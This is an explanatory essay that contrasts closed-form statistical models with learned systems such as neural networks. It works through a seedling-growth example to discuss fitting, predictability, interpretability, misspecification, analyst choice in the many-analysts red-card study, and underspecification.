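# Predictability and Specifiability of Learned Systems Compared with Closed-Form Statistical Models

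## What are closed-form statistical models and learned systems?

A statistical model is a mathematical rule that relates observable quantities to a quantity people want to know, such as a flat's floor area to its rent, or a patient's age and blood pressure to the chance of a stroke. The rule contains adjustable numbers that analysts choose using recorded cases. For most of the history of statistics, the rule was a short formula that a person had picked. The standard way of choosing its numbers is least squares, which Gauss and Legendre invented independently around 1800 to predict the orbits of asteroids and other bodies, as the blog essay *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* recounts.

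A neural network, the kind of model behind today's chatbots and image recognisers, also turns inputs into outputs and has open numbers, often billions of them. But a computer, rather than a person, finds the network's rule, by repeatedly adjusting those numbers until the outputs come close to what the designers asked for. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), people design the rules of training, and the particular behaviours emerge from that training.

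A *closed-form model* maps inputs to outputs using a short formula that is fixed in advance except for a few numbers estimated from data. A *learned system* uses a rule found by an automated search over a very large set of functions. The difference affects how well people can predict what a model will do, explain why, and get it to do what they intended.

### Fitting a line

Suppose a gardener measures a seedling once a week and records four data points, each giving the week and the height in centimetres: (0, 1), (1, 3), (2, 4) and (3, 6). *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (Wang and Ji, 2025) divides building a model from such data into three steps: choosing a function, choosing a loss and estimating the parameters. The simplest function is a straight line, y = a + bx. The unknown numbers a and b are its *parameters*: a is the height at week 0 and b is the growth per week.

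A *loss* is a number that measures how badly a choice of parameters matches the data. The usual loss for a line is the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared gaps between predicted and measured heights. Squaring stops gaps above and below the line from cancelling, and it penalises one large miss more than several small ones. The line y = 1 + 2x passes through the first two points and misses the other two by 1 cm each, so its loss is 0.5. *Fitting* means finding the parameters with the lowest loss.

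For a line, algebra does this in one go. Put the inputs in a matrix X, with one row per observation and a leading column of ones for the intercept, and put the measured heights in a vector y. The loss, up to a constant factor, is (Xθ − y)ᵀ(Xθ − y), where θ stands for the pair (a, b). Its derivative is 2XᵀXθ − 2Xᵀy. Setting that to zero and solving gives

θ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy.

For the seedling, XᵀX is the matrix with rows (4, 6) and (6, 14), and Xᵀy is (14, 29). The inverse of XᵀX is one twentieth of the matrix with rows (14, −6) and (−6, 4). Multiplying this inverse by Xᵀy gives a = (196 − 174)/20 = 1.1 and b = (−84 + 116)/20 = 1.6. The fitted line is y = 1.1 + 1.6x. Its loss is 0.05, and at x = 10 it predicts 17.1 cm.

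The formula works only if XᵀX has an inverse, which requires at least as many observations as parameters and no input column that is a linear combination of the others. The loss is then bowl-shaped with one lowest point, so everyone who fits a line to these four points by least squares gets 1.1 and 1.6.

A fitting procedure's *hypothesis space* is the set of all functions it could return. Here it is the set of straight lines, each specified by two numbers. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, treats the choice of this set as the main difference between economic modelling and machine learning. Both pick the function with the lowest loss in some set, but economists usually start from a small set with a structure they can interpret, while machine learning usually starts from a large set that a computer can search efficiently.

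### A neural network on the same points

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, or neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer before, adds an offset, and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The weights and offsets are the parameters. A network with three neurons between input and output can represent this function:

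f(x) = 1 + 2·max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2).

The network passes through all four seedling points, so its loss is zero. Between the points, its graph is made of straight segments, and its output at week 10 is 20 cm. It has ten parameters: three weights and three offsets going into the neurons, three weights coming out, and a final offset. More neurons allow more bends. Liang cites a 1989 theorem that a network with a single intermediate layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs if it has enough neurons.

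The weights of a real network are usually found by *gradient descent*, which Cauchy devised in 1847. To fit the line, the method starts from a guess, a = 0 and b = 0, where the loss is 15.5. It then computes the gradient, which is how steeply the loss changes as each parameter changes. Here the gradient is (−7, −14.5), so raising either parameter would lower the loss. The method then moves each parameter a small way in the direction that lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.1, the new values are a = 0.7 and b = 1.45, and the loss drops to 0.47. Another step gives 0.825 and 1.675, with a loss of 0.08. After about seventy steps, the parameters agree with the exact answer to two decimal places. With a step size of 0.3, each move overshoots by more than the last, and the procedure never settles.

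Training a network repeats this on a much larger scale. The computer sets the weights to random values, runs some examples through the layers, measures the loss, and works backwards through the layers with the chain rule of calculus to find the slope for every weight. It then adjusts all the weights slightly and moves on to the next examples. A network's loss generally has many dips and ridges, unlike the line's single bowl, so the procedure is not generally guaranteed to end at the lowest point. Wang and Ji nevertheless call iterative methods essentially the only feasible option, because no formula solves for a network's weights.

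The network has zero loss on the four points but can still predict new data worse than the line does. Suppose the gardener had kept back a fifth measurement, 7 cm at week 4. The line predicts 7.5 and the network 8, so the line's squared error on the new point is 0.25 and the network's is 1. A function *overfits* when it follows the quirks of its own data and does worse on new data. The standard check is a *held-out test*, in which analysts fit the function on part of the data and measure its loss on the rest. When data are scarce, they rotate the held-out part so that every observation is used for testing once, and average the results. Both versions of the test estimate performance only on new cases from the same source, so the gardener would learn nothing from them about a different species.

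### What the designer fixes

Someone who fits a line decides nearly everything about the result before seeing the data. The output will change by the same amount for every unit of x, and the data determine that amount. Liang's main example makes a more substantive assumption. An economist wants to predict the sure payment a person would accept in place of a lottery, and assumes that people maximise expected utility, with one parameter α for their attitude to risk. For prizes z with probabilities p, the predicted payment is (Σ p·zᵅ)^(1/α). For an even chance of 100 or nothing, the formula gives 50 when α is 1 and 25 when α is 0.5. The data determine the estimate of α, but the fitted model will always describe choices in terms of risk aversion.

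The designer of a network specifies its function only indirectly, by choosing the *architecture* (how many layers and neurons, and how they connect), the training data, the *objective* (the loss to minimise), and the *search rule* (the random starting values, the step size and when to stop). Together, these choices determine the function through a computation that may take months, and the designer sees the function only afterwards.

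A neural network differs from a closed-form statistical model in how many different functions its weights can express, and in that nobody gave any single weight a meaning. The parameters of a statistical model are "usually interpretable and of special interest", for instance the effect of a treatment, according to *Road Map for Choosing Between Statistical Modeling and Machine Learning*, a guide from the statistician's side. People also often describe the contrast in terms of whether the number of parameters is fixed in advance, but this separates only some learned systems from statistical models. The machine-learning FAQ *What are the main differences between statistical modeling and machine learning?* says that statisticians specify the number of parameters upfront, while machine-learning practitioners often leave the structure of the model open. This fits decision trees that grow with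 the data, but a network's architecture also fixes the number of weights before training starts.

### Three meanings of "closed form"

Mathematicians have no agreed definition of "closed form." *Closed Forms* (Borwein and Crandall, 2010) compares seven attempts to define it and concludes that the meaning varies with the community and the period. When people apply the phrase to models, they conflate three things: a short fixed formula for the function, an analytic solution for the fit, and a small hypothesis space. They rarely notice because a line fitted by least squares has all three.

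*D-CIPHER* (2022), a method that searches for differential equations in data, counts an expression as closed-form if it combines finitely many variables, constants, arithmetic operations and well-known functions. The paper concedes that a deep neural network satisfies this definition, but excludes networks because the expression would be too long. The distinction therefore depends on length, and there is no sharp line between short and long. Networks range from the three-neuron example above, which fits on one line of text, to ones with a billion weights, which would fill thousands of books.

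The term "analytic solution" describes how a model is fitted, not the form of the fitted function. *An Asymptotic Framework for Closed-Form Estimators from Surrogate Estimating Equations* (Teplitsky and Zimmerman, 2026) reserves "closed form" for estimates that can be written as an explicit expression in the data, and excludes the output of numerical optimisation. Very simple models often don't meet this standard. The gamma distribution, for example, is a common model for positive quantities such as waiting times. Even when its shape is the only unknown parameter, finding the best-fitting value means solving an equation that has no standard explicit solution. Teplitsky and Zimmerman replace this equation with a nearby one that has an explicit solution, both for speed and because an explicit expression shows how the estimate depends on the data.

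In the seedling example, the least-squares formula makes the predicted height at week 10 a weighted sum of the four measured heights, with weights −2.3, −0.6, 1.1 and 2.8. The weights depend only on the weeks of measurement, so the gardener could have calculated them before measuring anything. If the last reading was 1 cm too high, the forecast is 2.8 cm too high.

*Logistic regression* has a short formula and a small hypothesis space but no analytic fit. It predicts a probability, such as the chance that a seedling survives the winter, as 1/(1 + exp(−(a + bx))). Because the parameters sit inside an exponential, the equations for the best a and b have no general explicit solution. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) solves them with Newton's method, which replaces the equations with a linear approximation at the current guess, solves that, and repeats from the new guess. The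 lack of an explicit solution matters little because the fit usually has a single best point, so two analysts who run the procedure to the end get the same a and b.

*Kernel ridge regression* is the opposite case, with an analytic fit over an enormous hypothesis space. The analyst supplies a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that scores how similar two inputs are. Singh and Vijaykumar (2023), in *Kernel Ridge Regression Inference with Applications to Preference Data*, give the fitted function as

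f(x) = Kₓ(K + nλI)⁻¹Y,

where K holds the similarities between all pairs of the n training cases, Kₓ the similarities between the new case and each of them, Y the observed outcomes, and λ sets a penalty on functions that change too abruptly. One of their examples takes a person's employment history over 25 years, in or out of work each year, as the input. There are 2²⁵ such histories, over 33 million, and the functions on them form a space with as many dimensions. No analyst could run an ordinary regression with 33 million columns. The formula never needs them, because it works only with the n-by-n table of similarities. With the Gaussian kernel, where similarity falls off along a bell curve, the space is infinite-dimensional and contains an approximation to any continuous function on a bounded range, as the survey *Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Space, Mercer's Theorem, Eigenfunctions, Nyström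 Method* (2021) explains.

With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, this method can fit the four seedling points arbitrarily closely if λ is small enough. Its forecasts can still be poor, even though the fit has an explicit formula. At week 10 it predicts a height of zero to seven decimal places, because week 10 is so far from the training weeks that every similarity in the sum is almost zero.

Some systems combine the two. *Closed-Form Last Layer Optimization* (2025) deals with neural networks trained under a squared loss. If the inner layers stay fixed, a formula like the one for fitting a line gives the best weights for the last layer, but the inner layers have no such formula.

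| Model | Short formula fixed in advance | Analytic fit | Small hypothesis space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, least squares | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Logistic regression | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kernel ridge regression, Gaussian kernel | No, one term per training case | Yes | No |
| Equation search, as in *D-CIPHER* | Short, but the search finds it | No | No |
| Network with solved last layer | No | Last layer only | No |
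| Ordinary neural network | No | No | No |

Closed-form models and learned systems therefore differ by degree on three axes, and two models can be close on one and far apart on another. Of the three, the analytic fit probably matters least for whether people can understand and control the result. A larger hypothesis space also needs more data. The *Road Map* offers a rule of thumb for medical data: a regression whose effects mostly add up needs about 20 recorded events (such as deaths) per candidate predictor, and machine learning needs about 200. Statisticians routinely enlarge a regression's hypothesis space by adding curved effects and interactions, so the difference in size is also a matter of degree. The *Road Map* acknowledges "some truth" in the complaint that it draws a false dichotomy.

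*The uneasy relationship* argues against a smooth spectrum. It says that training a deep network is like fitting a regression in its mathematics and code, but like teaching a student in its results: more varied data help where they might harm a classical fit, and the internal representations prove useful for tasks nobody trained the network on. If that is right, a very large network differs from a regression in kind as well as in size. But the claim is about what networks achieve, and a model at the far end of every column in the table can still behave in ways its position would not suggest.

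### Predictability, interpretability and specifiability

*Predictability* is how well people can anticipate a model's behaviour on given inputs before they run or release it. *Interpretability* is how fully a person can correctly explain why a model gives its outputs. *Specifiability* is how fully people can state the intended outputs in advance and build them into the model. All three are matters of degree and concern the model rather than the world. For example, the gardener can be certain that the line gives 17.1 at week 10 without knowing how tall the plant will be.

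The fitted line is about as predictable as a model can be, since anyone can compute its output for any week by hand. It is also interpretable, because the forecast for week 10 is a starting height of 1.1 cm plus ten weeks of growth at 1.6 cm per week. It is less specifiable. Suppose the gardener knows that the seedling belongs to a dwarf variety that stops growing at 12 cm. The line passes 12 cm shortly before week 7 and keeps rising, and no choice of a and b that fits the four points will make it level off. The gardener can predict the error exactly and explain it completely, but can remove it only by using a model that isn't a straight line.

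A model can become harder to interpret while remaining predictable. If the gardener's notebook records time in both weeks and days, the line can have a coefficient for each. A coefficient of 1.6 per week and zero per day gives the same forecasts as zero per week and 1.6/7 per day, and so does any mixture of the two. The forecasts can be computed as before, but there is no longer an answer to how much of the height is due to the weeks.

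A network can be specifiable in one respect and still be hard to interpret. If the gardener adds a final step that replaces any output above 12 with 12, the limit holds for every input. The rest of the intended behaviour is harder to build in. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who contrasts ordinary programs, which automate what people can specify, with trained networks, which automate what people can verify. A cap of 12 cm is easy to write down, but designers can at best recognise "a helpful answer" or "a picture of a cat" when they see one, so they have to train on a score or on examples that stand in for the specification.

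## What does a fixed model guarantee, and when do the guarantees fail?

The line fitted to the seedling predicts 17.1 cm for week 10. Because the gardener fixed the form of the line in advance, a statistician can also calculate how far off that prediction is likely to be, if certain assumptions about the plant and the measurements hold.

### If the line is the right form

Suppose that heights really follow a straight line plus random error:

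height = A + Bx + ε,

where A and B are the unknown true values and ε is the error in a given week, from a badly held ruler, a dry spell or anything else outside the formula. The least-squares estimate of B is a weighted sum of the four measured heights, with weights −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The weights add up to zero, so A drops out. Multiplied by the weeks 0, 1, 2 and 3, they add up to one, which leaves B plus a weighted sum of the errors. If the errors average zero in every week, the estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that over many repetitions of the experiment it would average exactly B.

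The *standard error* measures how much the estimate would vary between repetitions. If the errors in different weeks are uncorrelated and have the same variance σ², the variance of the slope is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, or 0.2σ². The gardener doesn't know σ² but can estimate it from the gaps between the points and the fitted line, which are −0.1, 0.3, −0.3 and 0.1. Their squares sum to 0.20, and dividing by 2 (four observations minus two fitted parameters) gives an estimate of 0.1 for σ². The standard error is therefore √(0.2 × 0.1), or about 0.14.

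Calculating an interval also requires knowing the shape of the error distribution. If the errors are normally distributed, the difference between the estimated slope and B, divided by the standard error, follows Student's t distribution. With two degrees of freedom, 95% of that distribution lies within ±4.30, so the 95% interval for the slope is 1.6 ± 0.6.

A *prediction interval* covers a new measurement. The forecast for week 10 weights the four heights by −2.3, −0.6, 1.1 and 2.8, whose squares sum to 14.7. The new measurement's own error raises the total variance to 15.7σ². The margin is 4.30 × √(15.7 × 0.1), or about 5.4, so the interval is 17.1 ± 5.4, from 11.7 to 22.5 cm. If the gardener repeated the exercise many times, 95% of the intervals would contain the height measured at week 10. The interval is wide partly because week 10 is far from the data and partly because four points give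 only a rough estimate of σ. If the gardener knew from long experience that σ² was 0.1, the multiplier would fall to 1.96 and the margin to 2.5 cm.

| Result | True mean is a line in weeks 0–3 | Errors uncorrelated, with equal variance | Errors normal | Same line holds at week 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope estimate of 1.6 is unbiased | Needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Standard error of 0.14 | Needed | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
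| Slope interval, 1.6 ± 0.6 | Needed | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Prediction interval, 17.1 ± 5.4 | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |

The assumption of uncorrelated errors is doubtful here because all four measurements come from one plant, and a plant that is above the line in week 2 will probably still be above it in week 3. If the errors are correlated, the slope estimate is still unbiased, but the standard error of 0.14 is wrong.

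### If the plant stops growing

Now suppose the plant stops growing after week 3 and stays at 5.9 cm. The gardener's four measurements don't change, so neither do the fitted line and the interval for week 10, which runs from 11.7 to 22.5 cm. The lower end of that interval is almost 6 cm above the plant's actual height. With σ² at 0.1, only about 2% of such intervals would contain the height at week 10, instead of the nominal 95%. If the plant levels off at 12 cm instead, this interval contains the true height, but only about 42% of such intervals would. The gardener can't determine which case applies by testing the four points, because the growth levels off after the last measurement.

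If measurements continue past the bend, least squares still returns a line, but its slope depends on when the gardener measured. Suppose there is no measurement error, and the plant grows 1.6 cm a week until week 3 and then stops. A gardener who measures it in weeks 0 to 3 gets a slope of 1.6, one who measures in weeks 0 to 6 gets 0.8, and one who starts in week 3 gets zero. All three calculations are correct, because each finds the line that best approximates the curve over the weeks measured.

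*Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) develops this into a general account of regression with a wrong formula. It defines the slope as a property of the best linear approximation to the data's true distribution, so the slope has a meaning whether or not the true relation is a line. It also shows that the slope depends on how the inputs are distributed if and only if the true relation is nonlinear. Two studies can therefore use the same variables and the same model, reach different slopes, and both be right. People who pool studies often see such differences and call them parameter heterogeneity. The choice of inputs also adds random variation. A gardener who picked weeks 2, 3, 5 and 6 at random would get a slope of 0.32, even with a perfect ruler. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) extends the results to other kinds of regression and describes correct specification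 as "a mere ideal".

Much of this theory goes back to the econometrician Halbert White, whose *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* appeared in 1982. *Maximum likelihood* chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable, and with normal errors of equal variance it gives the same line as least squares. Lecture notes from Stanford University sketch what happens when the model is wrong. Let g be the true distribution of the data and f(x|θ) the model's distribution with parameters θ. With plenty of data, maximum likelihood picks the θ that maximises the average of log f(X|θ), and

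E[log f(X|θ)] = E[log g(X)] − D(g‖f(x|θ)),

where the averages are over the true distribution and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The term E[log g(X)] doesn't involve θ, so the best θ is the one that minimises the divergence. More data therefore bring the estimate closer to the best member of the chosen family, and if the truth lies outside the family, no amount of data will reach it. White also showed that the standard significance tests are invalid in this situation, and gave more general ones that remain valid.

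For a regression, the repair is the *sandwich estimator*. The usual variance formula uses one σ² for all observations. The sandwich replaces it with the squared residual of each observation:

(XᵀX)⁻¹ (XᵀDX) (XᵀX)⁻¹,

where D is a diagonal matrix of squared residuals. Buja and colleagues compared the two on data from 505 census tracts in Los Angeles, in a regression relating homelessness to income, vacancy, land use and other characteristics. For the percentage of industrial land, the usual standard error was 0.32 and the sandwich 0.59. The ratio of the estimate to its standard error fell from 2.8, which most researchers would report as a finding, to about 1.5, which they would not. For median income the usual standard error was too large, at 0.19 against 0.11.

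The sandwich formula is valid only in large samples. For the seedling it gives 0.06, less than half the usual figure, but four points are too few to trust it. The formula is also sensitive to outliers. Even in a large sample, it corrects only the uncertainty about the slope of the best-fitting line. It doesn't correct a forecast for week 10, because that depends on whether the plant is anywhere near the line.

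Textbooks advise checking a model for misspecification before trusting it. Buja and colleagues think analysts should always do this, but they point out two limits. Almost any curve looks straight over a narrow enough range of inputs. And in regressions with many inputs, the residuals tend to fit the model's assumptions even when the true errors don't, so a model can pass its checks and still be wrong.

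### Breiman's case against data models

The statistician Leo Breiman had made a broader version of this complaint years earlier. When he joined the Berkeley faculty after thirteen years as a consultant, he was surprised that articles in the leading journals all began by assuming a model for the data. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, divided his field into two cultures. Statisticians in the data-modelling culture assume that a particular formula with random noise produced the data, estimate its parameters and draw conclusions from them. Those in the algorithmic culture treat the process behind the data as unknown and look for any function that predicts well. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the data-modelling culture, and he thought this had led them to questionable conclusions and kept them away from interesting problems.

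His central argument is that conclusions drawn from a fitted model describe the model's mechanism, and they describe nature's mechanism only if the model imitates it well. He gives the example of a study of sex discrimination in university salaries, which regressed salary on gender and 25 measures of academic performance and found a gender coefficient significant at the 5% level. People accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination, though nobody had asked whether a linear formula could have produced the salaries.

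Breiman also thought that the standard checks were too weak to detect a poor model reliably. He simulated data with seven inputs and a controlled amount of curvature, and the usual goodness-of-fit tests didn't reject a linear model until the curvature was extreme. He reports that William Cleveland, one of the founders of residual analysis, admitted at a seminar that the method could not uncover a bad fit in more than four or five dimensions. Breiman describes his simulation in only a few sentences, and a remark at a seminar is weak evidence, but the limits that Buja and colleagues describe also suggest that the checks are weak.

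If the checks are weak, many models will pass them, and these can support different conclusions. Breiman gives the example of choosing the best five predictors out of 30. There are about 140,000 possible sets, and usually many of them have errors within 1% of the lowest. He writes out three such equations, in which only one predictor appears more than once, and notes that each gives a different account of which variables matter. He found the same problem with decision trees and neural networks.

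Breiman proposed judging every model by testing it on held-out data instead. He favoured *random forests*, which grow many decision trees with some randomness in each and combine their predictions by majority vote. An earlier project had compared 18 classification methods, including neural networks and closed-form methods such as linear discriminant analysis. On the project's four data sets with separate test data, his forests ranked first every time, while the next best method had an average rank of 7.3. This is good evidence about accuracy, but only on new cases from the same source.

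In one of several replies the journal printed, David Cox, who had introduced the most widely used model for survival times, called Breiman's picture of mainstream statistics a caricature with some truth in it. He accepted that a purely empirical method might be better for short-term economic forecasting or flood warnings. But he pointed out that people often want predictions for conditions unlike those in the data, such as how an epidemic will develop or how many fewer cancers there would be if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. He argued that such predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. He also suspected that poor data and poor study design limit conclusions more often than crude analysis does.

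Cox's argument applies to the seedling. A gardener who follows Breiman's advice and tests the line on more measurements from weeks 0 to 3 will find that it predicts them well, but will learn nothing about week 10. Knowing from botany that the plant is a dwarf variety would help. Cox also qualified the guarantees, describing standard errors and intervals as guides that hold under idealised conditions and are "often lower bounds to real uncertainty".

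Bradley Efron wrote that at first glance Breiman's paper looked like an argument for "black boxes with lots of knobs to twiddle". He warned that new methods always look better than old ones, since researchers can easily pick favourable examples or put less effort into tuning the old method. He also thought complicated methods were harder to criticise. By 2001, anyone could check the efficiency of a logistic regression, but analysing the limits of a newer algorithm was a serious research project. Efron also thought Breiman overstated the importance of prediction. A post office only needs to read handwritten addresses correctly, but most statistical studies aim to identify causes.

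Twenty years later, in *Reflections on Breiman's Two Cultures of Statistical Modeling*, Gelman (2021) agreed with Breiman that flexible predictive methods are valuable for complex problems, but thought he had been wrong to dismiss Bayesian statistics, which combines data with prior assumptions about the parameters. Gelman saw Bayesian models as another way to fit many parameters while limiting overfitting, without requiring anyone to believe the model is true. He went further than Breiman in saying that there is typically no "data mechanism" at all, known or unknown, when people apply results to a new setting. He also noted, following Breiman, that a logistic regression with several predictors is not so easy to understand either.

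Cox and Efron defend closed-form models mainly as aids to thinking about causes and mechanisms, and because the models' weaknesses are easier to find. Neither claims that the assumptions behind the classical guarantees usually hold, and neither reply relies much on the guarantee that 95% of intervals will contain the true value.

### One data set, twenty-nine answers

All the guarantees so far take the model's form as given, but in practice an analyst chooses it, usually from many candidates. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) measured how much that choice matters. They gave 29 teams, with 61 analysts in total, the same data and asked them all whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones.

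The data covered 2,053 players from the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and 3,147 referees. For each of 146,028 player-referee pairs, the data included the number of matches and red cards, and details such as the player's position, height and club. Two raters had scored players' skin tone from photographs on a five-point scale. Each team chose its own method, received comments from other teams before any team had seen another's results, and could then revise its analysis.

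The coordinators converted every result to an *odds ratio*, where 1 means no relation and 1.31 means the odds of a red card are 31% higher for the darkest-skinned players than for the lightest. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive relation, and nine found no significant relation. Between them, the teams used 21 different combinations of control variables.

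The full range exaggerates the disagreement. Of the 29 estimates, 24 lie between 1.02 and 1.48, and the two largest are very imprecise (the interval around 2.93 runs from 0.11 to 78.66). No team found a significant negative relation. But the teams' intervals were a poor guide to how far other competent analysts would disagree. Three teams reported estimates of 1.03 (95% interval 1.01 to 1.05), 1.21 (1.20 to 1.21) and 1.71 (1.70 to 1.72), and none of these intervals overlap. The conversion to odds ratios may account for part of this, and the teams that reported 1.21 and 1.71 did not allow for the same players and referees appearing in many pairings, which makes an interval too narrow. Still, a standard error describes how an estimate would vary if the data were drawn again and the model stayed the same, not how it would vary if somebody else chose the model.

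Silberzahn and colleagues looked for simpler explanations for the spread. Teams with more statistical expertise disagreed among themselves about as much as the others did. Methods that other analysts rated highly gave a median estimate of 1.31, and lower-rated ones 1.28. Team leaders' initial beliefs were not significantly related to their results. The study covers a single question and an unusually complicated data set, so it doesn't establish how large the spread would be in a simpler case, such as a two-group experiment. In a follow-up that was still under way, more than 40 analysts were reporting even more widely scattered results on another data set, including some significant effects in opposite directions.

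### The analyst's own search

These results support an objection to the contrast between closed-form models and learned systems. A single regression has a small hypothesis space, but an analyst who picks one regression out of many searches a much larger one. The 29 teams used 14 optional control variables between them, which gives 2¹⁴, or 16,384, possible combinations. They also chose mainly among three families of formula and four ways of handling repeated players and referees, which brings the total to almost 200,000 possible analyses. Many of these would be unreasonable, but readers who see only the one equation in a published article would probably not guess that there were so many.

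Even four points leave room for such a search. The formula

12 / (1 + exp(2.19 − 0.76x))

describes an S-shaped curve that levels off at 12 cm. It passes within 0.7 cm of every measurement and predicts 11.9 cm at week 10. The cubic

1 + 2x − x(x − 1)/2 + x(x − 1)(x − 2)/3

passes through all four points exactly and predicts 216 cm. Both are short formulas that a person can write down, and a gardener who tries all three and keeps the favourite has done by hand a little of what a training procedure does automatically.

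The search also undermines the guarantees, because the formulas for standard errors and intervals treat the chosen model as if the analyst had never considered another. If someone tests 20 unrelated variables, none of which has any effect, and reports whichever are significant at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Buja and colleagues make the same point about analysts who add terms to an equation after inspecting its residuals, though they consider this good practice for other reasons. The analyst's search is worse than a computer's in one respect, because the code for training a network records what it tried, whereas a researcher may not remember or report the regressions left out of the article.

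One response is *pre-registration*, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before they see the data. The model is then fixed in advance, as the theory assumes, and researchers can't choose an analysis because of the result it gives. But Silberzahn and colleagues point out that pre-registration would not have reduced the spread of results in their study, because the 29 teams would have registered 29 different plans. Registration also does not make a model correct. The gardener could register the straight line, follow the plan exactly, and still be off by 11 cm at week 10.

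A *specification curve* deals with the spread more directly. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, note that choices in data analysis are often "defensible, arbitrary, and motivated" all at once. They propose that researchers list all the analyses that are theoretically justified, statistically valid and not redundant, run every one, and plot the results in a single graph to see which choices change the answer. Researchers also test all the results jointly, for example by calculating how often so many significant results would occur if there were no effect. The published version, *Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020), applies this method to three findings from two earlier papers, on discrimination against people with distinctively Black names and on the effects of giving hurricanes female names. One finding was robust, one was weak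 and one was not robust at all. *Multiverse analysis*, which Steegen and colleagues introduced in 2016, also runs all the reasonable analyses but puts less weight on a joint test.

With either method, someone must decide which analyses belong on the list. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, ask when the options are truly arbitrary and when one is better justified than the rest. The red-card study involved such a dispute. Ten teams had controlled for a player's club or league, which the data recorded at only one date, although the red cards came from whole careers. The coordinators let those teams decide whether to keep these controls. Daniel Molden, a co-author of the study, objected that between 150 and 200 players per league move every year, so including the variables was plainly a mistake, not a defensible choice. Counting how many analyses agree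 cannot settle such a dispute. A specification curve for the seedling would run from 11.9 to 216 cm, but a gardener who knew that the plant was a dwarf variety would reject all but one of the formulas.

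## Why can equally accurate learned models behave differently?

The cubic that passes through all four seedling measurements predicts 216 cm for week 10. By adding one more term, the gardener can get almost any other forecast:

1 + 2x − x(x − 1)/2 + x(x − 1)(x − 2)/3 + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3).

The new term is zero in weeks 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the curve passes through every point whatever the value of c. In week 10 the term equals 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × c, or 5,040c. Setting c to −0.04 lowers the forecast to 14.4 cm, and setting it to 0.04 raises it to 417.6 cm.

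The gardener can't use a held-out test to choose between these curves if the test measurements come from the same three weeks. Between weeks 0 and 3, the product x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) stays between −1 and 1, so changing c from 0 to −0.04 moves the curve by at most 0.4 mm, which is too little to see on a ruler. The same change moves the forecast for week 10 by two metres. The 7 cm reading from week 4 would fix c at −1/6 and the forecast at −624 cm, but the gardener could then add a multiple of x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4), which would change the forecast without changing the curve's values at weeks 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4.

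*Underspecification* means that the training data and the objective leave many different, equally accurate models possible. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, apply the term to a whole training procedure if it could return many functions with about the same error on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Misspecification is a different problem, in which the hypothesis space contains no correct function. An underspecified procedure may be able to return an excellent function, but nothing in the data or the objective favors that function over the others.

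The *Rashomon set* is the set of all these near-equivalent functions. If H is the hypothesis space, R(f) the error of a function f, R* the lowest error in H and ε a margin that the analyst picks, the Rashomon set is

{f in H : R(f) ≤ R* + ε}.

Breiman took the name from the film Rashomon, whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) credits Fisher and colleagues with the formal definition in 2018. Definitions differ in which error they use. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) gives one version based on error in the whole population and another based on error in a validation set, and only the validation error is measurable. In the seedling example, the set contains the curve for every value of c, even when the margin is zero.

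Photographs can have the same ambiguity. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) points out that pictures of birds mostly show nature in the background and pictures of cars mostly show cities. A network can therefore label nearly all of them correctly by looking at either the object or the background. More pictures of the same kind won't show which it uses, but a picture of a bird in a street will. The paper concludes that accuracy on familiar data can't be used to choose a model for unfamiliar data without a further assumption.

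### Changing only the random seed

Training a network involves chance, mainly in the starting weights and the order of the examples, which the computer generates from a number called the *random seed*. A regression shows how the starting point can affect the result. Suppose again that the gardener's notebook records time in both weeks and days, and that the fitted line adds p cm per week and q cm per day. Any p and q with p + 7q = 1.6 fit equally well.

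If the gardener fits the line by gradient descent, every step changes q by seven times as much as p, because the number of days is always seven times the number of weeks. Starting from p = 0 and q = 0, the fit ends at p = 0.032 and q = 0.224. Starting from p = 1 and q = 0, it ends at p = 1.012 and q = 0.084. Both lines predict 17.1 cm for week 10, day 70. If somebody writes "week 10, day 7" by mistake, the first line predicts 3.0 cm and the second predicts 11.8 cm.

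D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect in large networks. They trained the same network several times, changing only the seed or some other arbitrary choice, and confirmed that the copies had nearly the same held-out accuracy. Then they ran *stress tests*, which use inputs that differ from the training data in a way that matters in practice. They measured how much the copies' results varied and checked whether held-out accuracy predicted which copy would do best.

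Variation in stress-test results among retrained copies of a network separates underspecification from another cause of failure. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious spots. The ink predicts cancer in such pictures, so any network that minimises error on them has to use it, and retrained copies should all share the defect. If some copies fail a stress test and others pass, the training data did not make the failure unavoidable.

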